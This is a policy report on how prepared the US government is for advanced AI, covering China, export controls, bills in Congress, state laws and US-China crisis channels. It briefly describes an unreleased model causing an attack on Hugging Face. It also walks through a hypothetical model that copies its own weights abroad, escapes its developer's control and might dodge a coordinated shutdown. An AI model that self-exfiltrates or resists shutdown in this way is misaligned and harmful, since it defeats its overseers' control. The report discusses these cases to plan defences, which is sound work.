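SCSP says China has at least two national programmes openly aiming at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also cites Xi's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Several Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose leaders have said so publicly.

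CNAS considers four readings of China's policy and concludes that the truth is a messy, still developing mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. Abraham and colleagues likewise cite evidence that China may care more about spreading existing AI through its economy than about AGI. The CNAS report deserves more weight than SCSP's because it is more recent and because SCSP was arguing for a programme that a Chinese race would justify. Even so, a government can change its priorities faster than a rival can build a response, and an American state project might be enough to change China's.

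The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. According to older figures from SCSP, private investment in AI was almost nine times as high in the United States as in China in 2023, but China generated about twice as much electricity in 2022. A theft could eliminate the lead in models overnight, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen models.

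The effect of a seven-month gap would also depend on how fast AI was improving at the time. In the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues modelled, fewer than two of the nine doublings in software quality happen in the first seven months, and about six happen in the last seven. A follower on exactly the same path, seven months behind, would go from having software about a third as good as the leader's to less than a fiftieth as good. If progress slowed down instead, the same gap might hardly matter.

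### Buying time with chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has tightened and loosened the limits several times. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent share for the US government. Chips affect how fast a developer can train models and how many copies it can run, so a shortage would hold back even a country that had already obtained a good model.

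Export controls delay a rival most when they start early. Suppose a Chinese project needs a million chips and can get 50,000 a month. If it started with none, it would need 20 months, and a control that halved the supply would add another 20. If it already had 900,000 chips, the same control would add only two months. Export controls are therefore close to useless as an emergency measure, and a government that waited for proof of a race would impose them too late.

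Buyers find ways around export controls on chips. Brundage cites a 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were flying hard drives of data to foreign data centres, where they could use chips they were not allowed to import. Over time, a shortage also gives China more reason to build its own chip industry. Brundage warns that two separate supply chains would make it harder to track the world's computing power and give the two countries less need to negotiate. Controls that gained the United States a year could therefore make a later agreement harder to verify.

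The time gained does little for preparedness unless someone uses it to prepare. If American developers used the extra year to train stronger models at full speed, the United States would have a longer lead but would still be just as short of inspectors, legal powers and plans.

### Is ambiguity or speed more dangerous?

Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which everyone expects AGI and nobody knows how close a rival has come. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while badly uncertain about each other. A faster and more open approach to AGI could shorten that period. AGI might then help prevent crises by predicting how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side.

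Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. Companies cut corners when they hurry, and in a military crisis automated systems might react to each other before anyone could intervene. He calls this a flash war, after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A leader who thought a rival was weeks from neutralising their own country's nuclear weapons might strike first. Cold War strategists had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, and Brundage doubts that anyone would have as long with AI.

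Kreps and Brundage also expect AI to advance at different speeds. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years after 2025, so on her timeline, going faster could still leave a decade or more before AGI. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Events in 2026 fit that assumption poorly, because an unreleased OpenAI prototype caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

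Much of Kreps's argument supports openness. A slow race in which each side could see enough of what the other was doing would also reduce the ambiguity she fears, while a fast, secret race would combine the danger she describes with the one Brundage describes. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that publishing capabilities could make a close race more reckless. Governments could begin by sharing facts that reassure a rival without revealing how close it is to catching up, such as who can order a shutdown and whether automated systems can launch an attack without a human decision.

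## How does division inside a country affect its readiness?

A government cannot tell a rival who is able to order a shutdown until its own politicians agree on the answer, and American politicians have not agreed. Their divisions weaken the country's readiness in five ways: laws stall, policy changes with the president, Washington and the states dispute who is in charge, committees and agencies compete for control, and people who distrust the government are less likely to do what it asks in an emergency. But division also lets states act when Congress does not, and it makes emergency powers harder to abuse.

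### Laws that stall

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law to regulate frontier developers, although most Americans wanted more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 per cent of respondents, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

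The most ambitious attempt began on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. It would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

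The draft drew opposition from several sides, though many opponents wanted a federal law of some kind. The AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, and the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft the day it came out. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, supported preemption but wanted a committee chairman to write the bill instead of Obernolte (Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026)). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

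The procedure would have been slow even without the opposition. As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved its share over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

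Stalled bills can also hold up fairly uncontroversial measures. The June draft would have extended the expiring 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Roll Call reports that Congress had not agreed on a long-term renewal partly because of political objections to CISA. An older, separate dispute could therefore leave a company with less legal protection for warning others when it notices an AI agent attacking its network.

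### Policy that changes with the president

A president can set AI policy without Congress, but the next president can undo that policy just as easily. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months before Donald Trump revoked it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report quarterly on their training runs, security and test results, but had not finished it when the order ended.

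Quarterly reports would not have warned anyone about the attack on Hugging Face, which took place over a few days. But by then officials would have had more than a year's practice reading developers' reports, and would probably have known whom to call at OpenAI.

The Commerce Department kept Biden's AI testing body but renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A law would protect it better against a change of president. The Super Intelligence Force has no such protection, so whoever takes office in January 2029 could abolish it with a signature. If transformative AI arrived in the 2030s, the government might have to rebuild its arrangements once or twice before it needed them.

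### Washington against the states

Congress has twice rejected attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption of state laws to the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). In December 2025 Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

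Colorado shows how such pressure can work without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, which covered decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before a judge had decided the case. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thought the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The group also argues that a president has no authority to override state laws by himself. That question remains unresolved because Colorado changed its law first.

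The cost of complying with conflicting state rules is a reasonable argument for a single national rule, but it is weak when applied to frontier safety laws, which cover a handful of very large companies with plenty of lawyers. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued on 1 December that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small companies (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

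On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time. Unless Congress acted, a state that found a serious new danger in the first year could not make a new rule about how developers build their models until the fourth.

In November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. States would remain free to respond, but people would still argue over which laws count as stricter. Suppose federal law required reports of many kinds of incident within 15 days, and a state required reports of only the gravest kind within 24 hours. The state law would have a stricter deadline but a narrower scope, and a court might need months to decide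 whether it survived.

### Competing committees and agencies

In November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to combine the Senate's work on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers. But Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Two incoming Democratic chairs, Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, did not endorse the idea either (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

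*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own committees' control. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said whether he wanted a new committee.

Such disputes can last for decades. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. It recommended a single main oversight committee in each chamber, but other committees kept much of their power and the number later passed 100. A new AI committee would not help either if it needed eight others to agree before it could send a bill to the floor.

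Competition can also keep lawmakers who have relevant information from asking the questions. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that in early December House Republicans angered Democrats by excluding the committee from interviews with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said its regular intelligence briefings made it uniquely well placed to ask how Nvidia's best chips had ended up in China. He also warned that the exclusion might delay getting to the truth, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

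### The main bills after the November 2026 election

In the November election Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

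The new majority can hold hearings and pass bills through the House, but it cannot make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Trump can then veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

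| Bill | Sponsors | Main federal power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee while Trahan rewrites it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
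| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | The NSA would review models before release | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department would test advanced models, including for loss of control | Not passed by the Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Advanced development would pause until a new agency existed | Introduced in both chambers in September |

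The first four bills would each put a different department or agency in charge. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to lead so that the public can see what it does, while Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the security clearances to replace a government review. Both arguments are sensible, but if Congress passed several of these bills without reconciling them, a developer in an emergency might receive one order from Commerce and a different one from Homeland Security.

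The FRONTIER Act would do the most to fill the gap in existing law, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote. Losing his support could make the bill more popular among Democrats but harder to get through the Senate and past the President.

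Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack and wanted a vote before January, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. It covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the prototype behind most of the damage was unreleased and that the attack began in a test. Gottheimer's bill has a similar limit, since it requires the NSA's review, which would take 30 to 60 days, only before release.

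The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what to include in a final law and had not settled the dispute over preemption (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*).

### The China argument and the party lines

Trump and Republican leaders often argue that regulation would help China win. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves and a moratorium on AI development would make the United States "lose our edge to China" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). Trump also treats AI as critical to international competition and has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

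Johnson's argument is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies. It barely applies to most of the measures in the bills. A developer that must report an incident within 24 hours can keep training in the meantime, and an audit every six months need not delay a model by even a week. Chinese developers face rules too, and how hard Beijing is racing for AGI is disputed.

Opponents of the administration also use China as an argument for more regulation. In November, a Republican committee chairman released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said Huang's conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws to protect the country. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported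 adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. Fear of China may therefore lead Congress to pass a law on exports before it passes one on what American developers do at home.

The dispute over AI only loosely follows party lines. Hawley, a conservative Republican, has sponsored AI bills with two Democratic senators. Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, and in June Trump said he planned to discuss government stakes in them. Cruz opposes a new committee but has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. Democrats disagreed with each other over Trahan's draft about as sharply as they did with Republicans.

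Industry is split too. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). But Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund, has spent millions to oppose regulation, according to more than 50 advocacy groups. The groups want Democratic leaders to refuse the fund's money and to keep allies of the large technology companies from chairing important committees (Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). OpenAI's support makes some critics wary. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, warned in September that developers could capture their auditors or use complicated rules to keep out competitors.

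Measures that both developers and safety advocates already accept probably have the best chance of passing. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as examples. These would help officials learn of a danger but not identify who could stop it.

### What the states can do without Congress

California, New York and Illinois adopted frontier safety laws while Congress was still debating. California requires large developers to report incidents, publish a risk plan, and send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. No federal law gives officials even the limited information about internal models that California's law provides.

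State laws also give Congress models to copy. Hendrix notes that the June draft seemed to draw on all three, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories trying out different approaches. More states may follow, because Democrats flipped six governorships in November and will hold 30.

In a national crisis, a state reporting law would do little beyond raising the alarm. California might learn within 24 hours that a model had become dangerous, but its officials would then have to persuade the federal government to act, and a fine imposed afterwards would not shut the model down. The law counts a loss of control as reportable if it causes death or injury, so an escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone might not qualify.

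Governors have their own emergency powers. In a declared emergency, California's governor can commandeer private property, which might include a data centre in Silicon Valley. But a model can run in Virginia or Texas, where a California order has no force, and a valid federal order would override a state one. A state also cannot restrict exports, direct the NSA or negotiate with China.

States would matter more in limiting the damage, because they oversee local police, hospitals and water supplies, and their governors can call out the National Guard. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. A sensible division would put the federal government in charge of the model and the states in charge of keeping services running, with both receiving the same incident reports.

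### Division as a check on emergency power

When different parties control Congress and the White House, a president finds it harder to abuse an emergency. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents, including the unpublished June letter to Anthropic. If the executive took control of a frontier model, committees led by the other party would have more reason to ask how the executive was using it.

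This check is slow, though, because a subpoena can take months to enforce if the White House resists. Officials who expect a hostile investigation may also write less down or wait for a lawyer's approval before stopping a model, and that delay could be harmful. Emergency legislation could reduce this problem by protecting officials who act in good faith and publish their reasons within a few days.

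Stalemate in Congress can also prevent mistakes, though it can block good laws as well as bad ones. If Congress had passed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, California could not have required the reports it now receives.

### Does distrust make a crisis worse?

The best evidence on trust comes from COVID-19. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They first adjusted infection rates for factors such as population density, altitude and income, and death rates among the infected for factors such as age. They then tested whether the remaining differences were associated with 12 preparedness indices, seven measures of healthcare capacity and ten social and political conditions.

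The preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. The United States, which ranked first in the best-known index in 2019, did badly. Countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have cut infections worldwide by 12.9 per cent (95 per cent uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8). For trust in other people, the figure was 40.3 per cent (24.3 to 51.4). Middle-income and rich countries with more trust also had higher vaccination rates.

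Division within a country can have a similar effect. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) matched deaths in Florida and Ohio to voters' party registration. After all adults became eligible for a Covid vaccine, the excess death rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and the gap was widest in counties with low vaccination rates. The records did not show who had been vaccinated, so attitudes to the vaccine are a likely but unproven explanation. In an AI emergency under a Republican president, Democrats might be the ones who doubted the government's instructions.

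The Lancet study does not show that preparation is useless. An index records whether a country has laboratories and plans, but it cannot easily measure whether leaders will use them. Countries with high trust may also differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. The study left most of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

A larger limit of the comparison with AI is that controlling a virus required hundreds of millions of people to change their behaviour for months, whereas stopping a model might need only a few companies to switch off some computers. Trust between those companies and the government could matter more than public trust. A developer that suspects officials of favouring its competitors will be slower to contact the government. The June order against Anthropic has already prompted such suspicions.

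Public trust would still matter if the model had spread or damaged essential services. Officials might ask people to disconnect their devices, ignore convincing fake messages or manage without card payments for several days. If half the country thought the emergency was a trick to help the President, many people would refuse. Leaders of both parties could agree in advance to see the evidence and speak to the public together. This would take little money or effort, but they would have to trust each other a little.

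### Would a centralised government do better?

A centralised government can move faster once its leaders decide to act. China closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, on 23 January 2020 and built a new hospital there in roughly ten days. The US president and state governors spent much of that year arguing over who should do what.

But leaders can only act on the information that reaches them. On 3 January, almost three weeks before the lockdown, Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease. The city's mayor later said on state television that he had needed permission from higher authorities to release information. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China had built an electronic system for hospitals to report new diseases directly to Beijing, but The New York Times reported in March 2020 that local officials had held reports back. An engineer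 at a Chinese AI company who reported that its best model was out of control might face similar pressure to stay quiet, especially if the government had praised that model.

Centralisation does not seem to be a reliable advantage. The Lancet study found no clear link between infection rates and how democratic a country was. Private companies in a democracy can also be slow to share bad news, as OpenAI was with the Medicare break-in. Protecting employees who speak out would help in either system. Obernolte's bill to do this for AI workers went to a House committee in May 2025, but by late November 2026 the committee had not taken it up for amendment or a vote.

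## What could rival governments prepare together?

The United States and China would each benefit from the other's warnings, because a model that escaped from a developer in one country could do damage in another within hours. Such warnings are unlikely to reach a foreign government if engineers cannot get bad news to their own. The two countries could also share test methods, limit military uses of AI, respond to incidents together, or slow development in both countries. The further they go down that list, the more one country stands to lose if the other lies.

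| Form of cooperation | What a government risks | Can the other side check? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other | Embarrassment, and clues about its models | Often, once the damage appears | Agreed in September, with no public sign that it is running |
| Sharing test methods | Hints about what its testers look for | Yes, by trying the method | The US Treasury expects it to happen |
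| Limits on military use | Slower reactions in battle | Hardly at all | An understanding between the two leaders, as the US describes it |
| Joint incident response | Exposure of logs and networks | Partly | A possible topic for talks |
| A joint slowdown | Its place in the race | Partly for chips and data centres, poorly for training runs | Trump opposes it, and China is reportedly wary |

### The talks of 2026

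Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that their governments had not held an official dialogue on the subject for two years. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, an AFP report in The Standard.

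Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the new talks could start within four to eight weeks, but in July the two governments still had not decided who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, according to Quartz (2026).

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington and proposed a system for AI alerts. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the alerts could cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and any action by an autonomous system that the other country might mistake for an attack. Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel that week. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day.

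ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. Both state that the two countries will use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that they agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The American text puts the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese text "in November". The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue". The White House said both sides had agreed to the American term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless as long as both names mean AI in general. If American officials later used their term only for the most advanced systems, the two governments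 could disagree about which incidents the channel covered.

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the countries to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline for the dialogue's next exchange. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted an hour. Trump also wanted to discuss trade, farm exports and Iran, so the leaders can't have gone into much technical detail about AI.

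### Does the incident channel work yet?

As far as is publicly known, the channel had not opened by early December. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which draws on the Russian broadcaster RT, reports that neither government explained after the September summit how the channel would operate, which agency would use it or what would count as an incident.

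Earlier talks give only a rough idea of who might staff a U.S.-China contact channel. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the previous round, while China's science, planning, internet and industry authorities played supporting roles. In 2026 the Treasury has done much of the negotiating, but it does not test frontier models. CAISI and CNCERT, China's computer emergency team, would be natural choices for the first contact because their staff could understand a technical report. They would also need permission to pass messages directly to a senior official.

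No published rule specifies what either country must report, and experts disagree about where the threshold should be. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

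Triolo's trigger would have covered the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an American company, while Chan's might well have excluded it. A low threshold would produce more warnings, but it would also give each government more chances to learn about the other's weaknesses. Triolo adds that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. At present, an American official willing to warn Beijing might have no information to send.

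### What makes a crisis line work

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct link the following August. Though nicknamed the red telephone, it was a set of teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language, so that translators had time to work and both leaders had an exact record. Operators tested the link every hour.

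In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI channel would need to carry this kind of message if, for example, an escaped American model began probing Chinese power stations.

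In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres for routine notices, such as those for missile test launches. Staff who exchange messages every week know that the equipment works and who will answer.

The United States and China had a defence hotline when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments promised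 to resume some of them (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

China withdrew contact in 2023 because it was angry with the United States, not because the equipment had failed. Some Chinese analysts also worry that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks by making them feel safer. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. It would be more likely to work if technical staff ran it outside the military dialogues and both governments promised to answer it whatever else was happening. The promise might not hold in a serious crisis, but refusing to answer would at least violate an agreement.

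### When should one government warn another?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The possible results are "escalate", meaning countries need to coordinate; "alert", meaning they should share information or offer help; and "discard", meaning no international response is necessary.

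Suppose engineers at a company in Hangzhou find that an unreleased model has copied its own weights to rented computers in Singapore and Oregon. The model has not attacked anyone.

| Criterion | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes, the logs show that the model started the transfer |
| 2. Does an existing legal exemption apply? | No, it is a commercial model |
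| 3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights get out, or did the developer lose control? | Yes, the weights got out and the developer lost control, so **escalate** |
| 4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Nobody knows yet |
| 5. Is there severe or catastrophic harm? | Not so far |
| 6. Does containment need several countries? | Yes, at least three |
| 7. Could one country suffer permanent damage that affects others? | Possibly, if the copies keep spreading |
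| 8. Was it a near miss that exposed a wider weakness? | No, the escape succeeded |

The third criterion is enough to justify a warning before anyone is harmed. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Chinese officials could therefore send a first warning within an hour, with the addresses of the rented computers and a digital fingerprint for recognising the copied files. They would not have to reveal the weights or how the company trained the model.

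Small changes to the story would change the result. If a firewall had blocked the transfer, the result would probably be an alert, since other developers might have the same weakness. If the model had belonged to a military laboratory, officials might discard the case at the second criterion because of an existing exemption, even though a rival would especially want to hear about it. Gomez and colleagues add no exemptions of their own, but they discarded a real case of military targeting because of an existing one.

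The first criterion is risky when nobody knows the cause of an incident. Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten cases, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In the first hours after an escape, officials in Oregon might see only an unexplained intrusion. For an urgent warning, it would make more sense to ask whether AI might be involved and correct the message later.

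National laws are a poor source of such warnings. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier safety law mostly require companies to report only after harm has happened, so an escape like this one might go unreported.

Ten cases are a small test, and the same people designed and applied the criteria. They propose exercises with officials as a further check. The criteria also don't address what the warning would reveal about the sender, a question rivals would ask.

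### Sharing ways to test models

Test methods may be the next easiest thing to share, after warnings. China wanted technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz, and Bessent's speech suggests that the United States is willing to discuss testing. A Brookings commentary recommends starting with a few narrowly defined risks that experts can treat as technical problems. Red lines and limits on releasing models would come later, if at all, once the two sides had built some trust.

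Some tests are safer to share than others. A method for checking whether an agent tries to leave its test environment would help both countries without giving either a weapon, but a detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen might teach someone how to design one. Each government could explain its method and keep some questions secret, since leaked questions inflate scores.

A simple first step would be for American and Chinese testers to run an agreed test on the same Chinese model with published weights, each in their own laboratory, and compare scores. Nobody would need to visit the other country or reveal an unreleased model. If the scores differed widely, the testers would learn that their methods were unreliable before anyone had to depend on them in an emergency.

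### Human control of military decisions

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By Bessent's account, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

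The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That could include weapons, but it could equally apply to chatbots. Until both governments publish the same wording, it is safer to treat the military understanding as an American account of a conversation.

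Even Bessent's version doesn't settle which decisions it covers or how involved a person must be. He spoke of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions, and a cyberattack might be a military decision without being a major action. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve 50 targets chosen by a computer is involved but can hardly judge whether the computer is right.

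A promise that a person will authorise every attack is almost impossible to check from outside. A drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for an order. The promise could still be useful if commanders on both sides built it into their training and explained to each other how a person authorises an attack. During a crisis, a Chinese general might then be slightly slower to assume that an American system had started shooting by itself.

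### Responding to an incident together

Bessent has said future talks could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The other government would learn from a warning that the Hangzhou model was loose, but a joint response would also require people in both countries to act on the same evidence at roughly the same time.

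A workable plan could let each government keep control of its own territory. Chinese investigators would work with the developer, American officials would deal with the cloud company in Oregon, and both would ask Singapore to disconnect the copies there. They would need to agree on the order, because if one country switched off its copies first, the model might detect this and move the others. Each government would also have to promise not to pursue the model into the other's networks unannounced.

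The main difficulty is sharing evidence. The most useful logs might also show how the developer trains its models, and an American agency would have good reason to study them. A shared list of network addresses and file fingerprints would reveal much less, but it might not be enough to explain the model's behaviour. The governments could rehearse with an invented model and invented logs, which would test the procedure without exposing real information.

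### Proposals to slow down together

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for a joint slowdown in AI development. Under Amodei's plan, developers would first admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. Companies would then coordinate the pace of progress, and finally governments would cooperate internationally.

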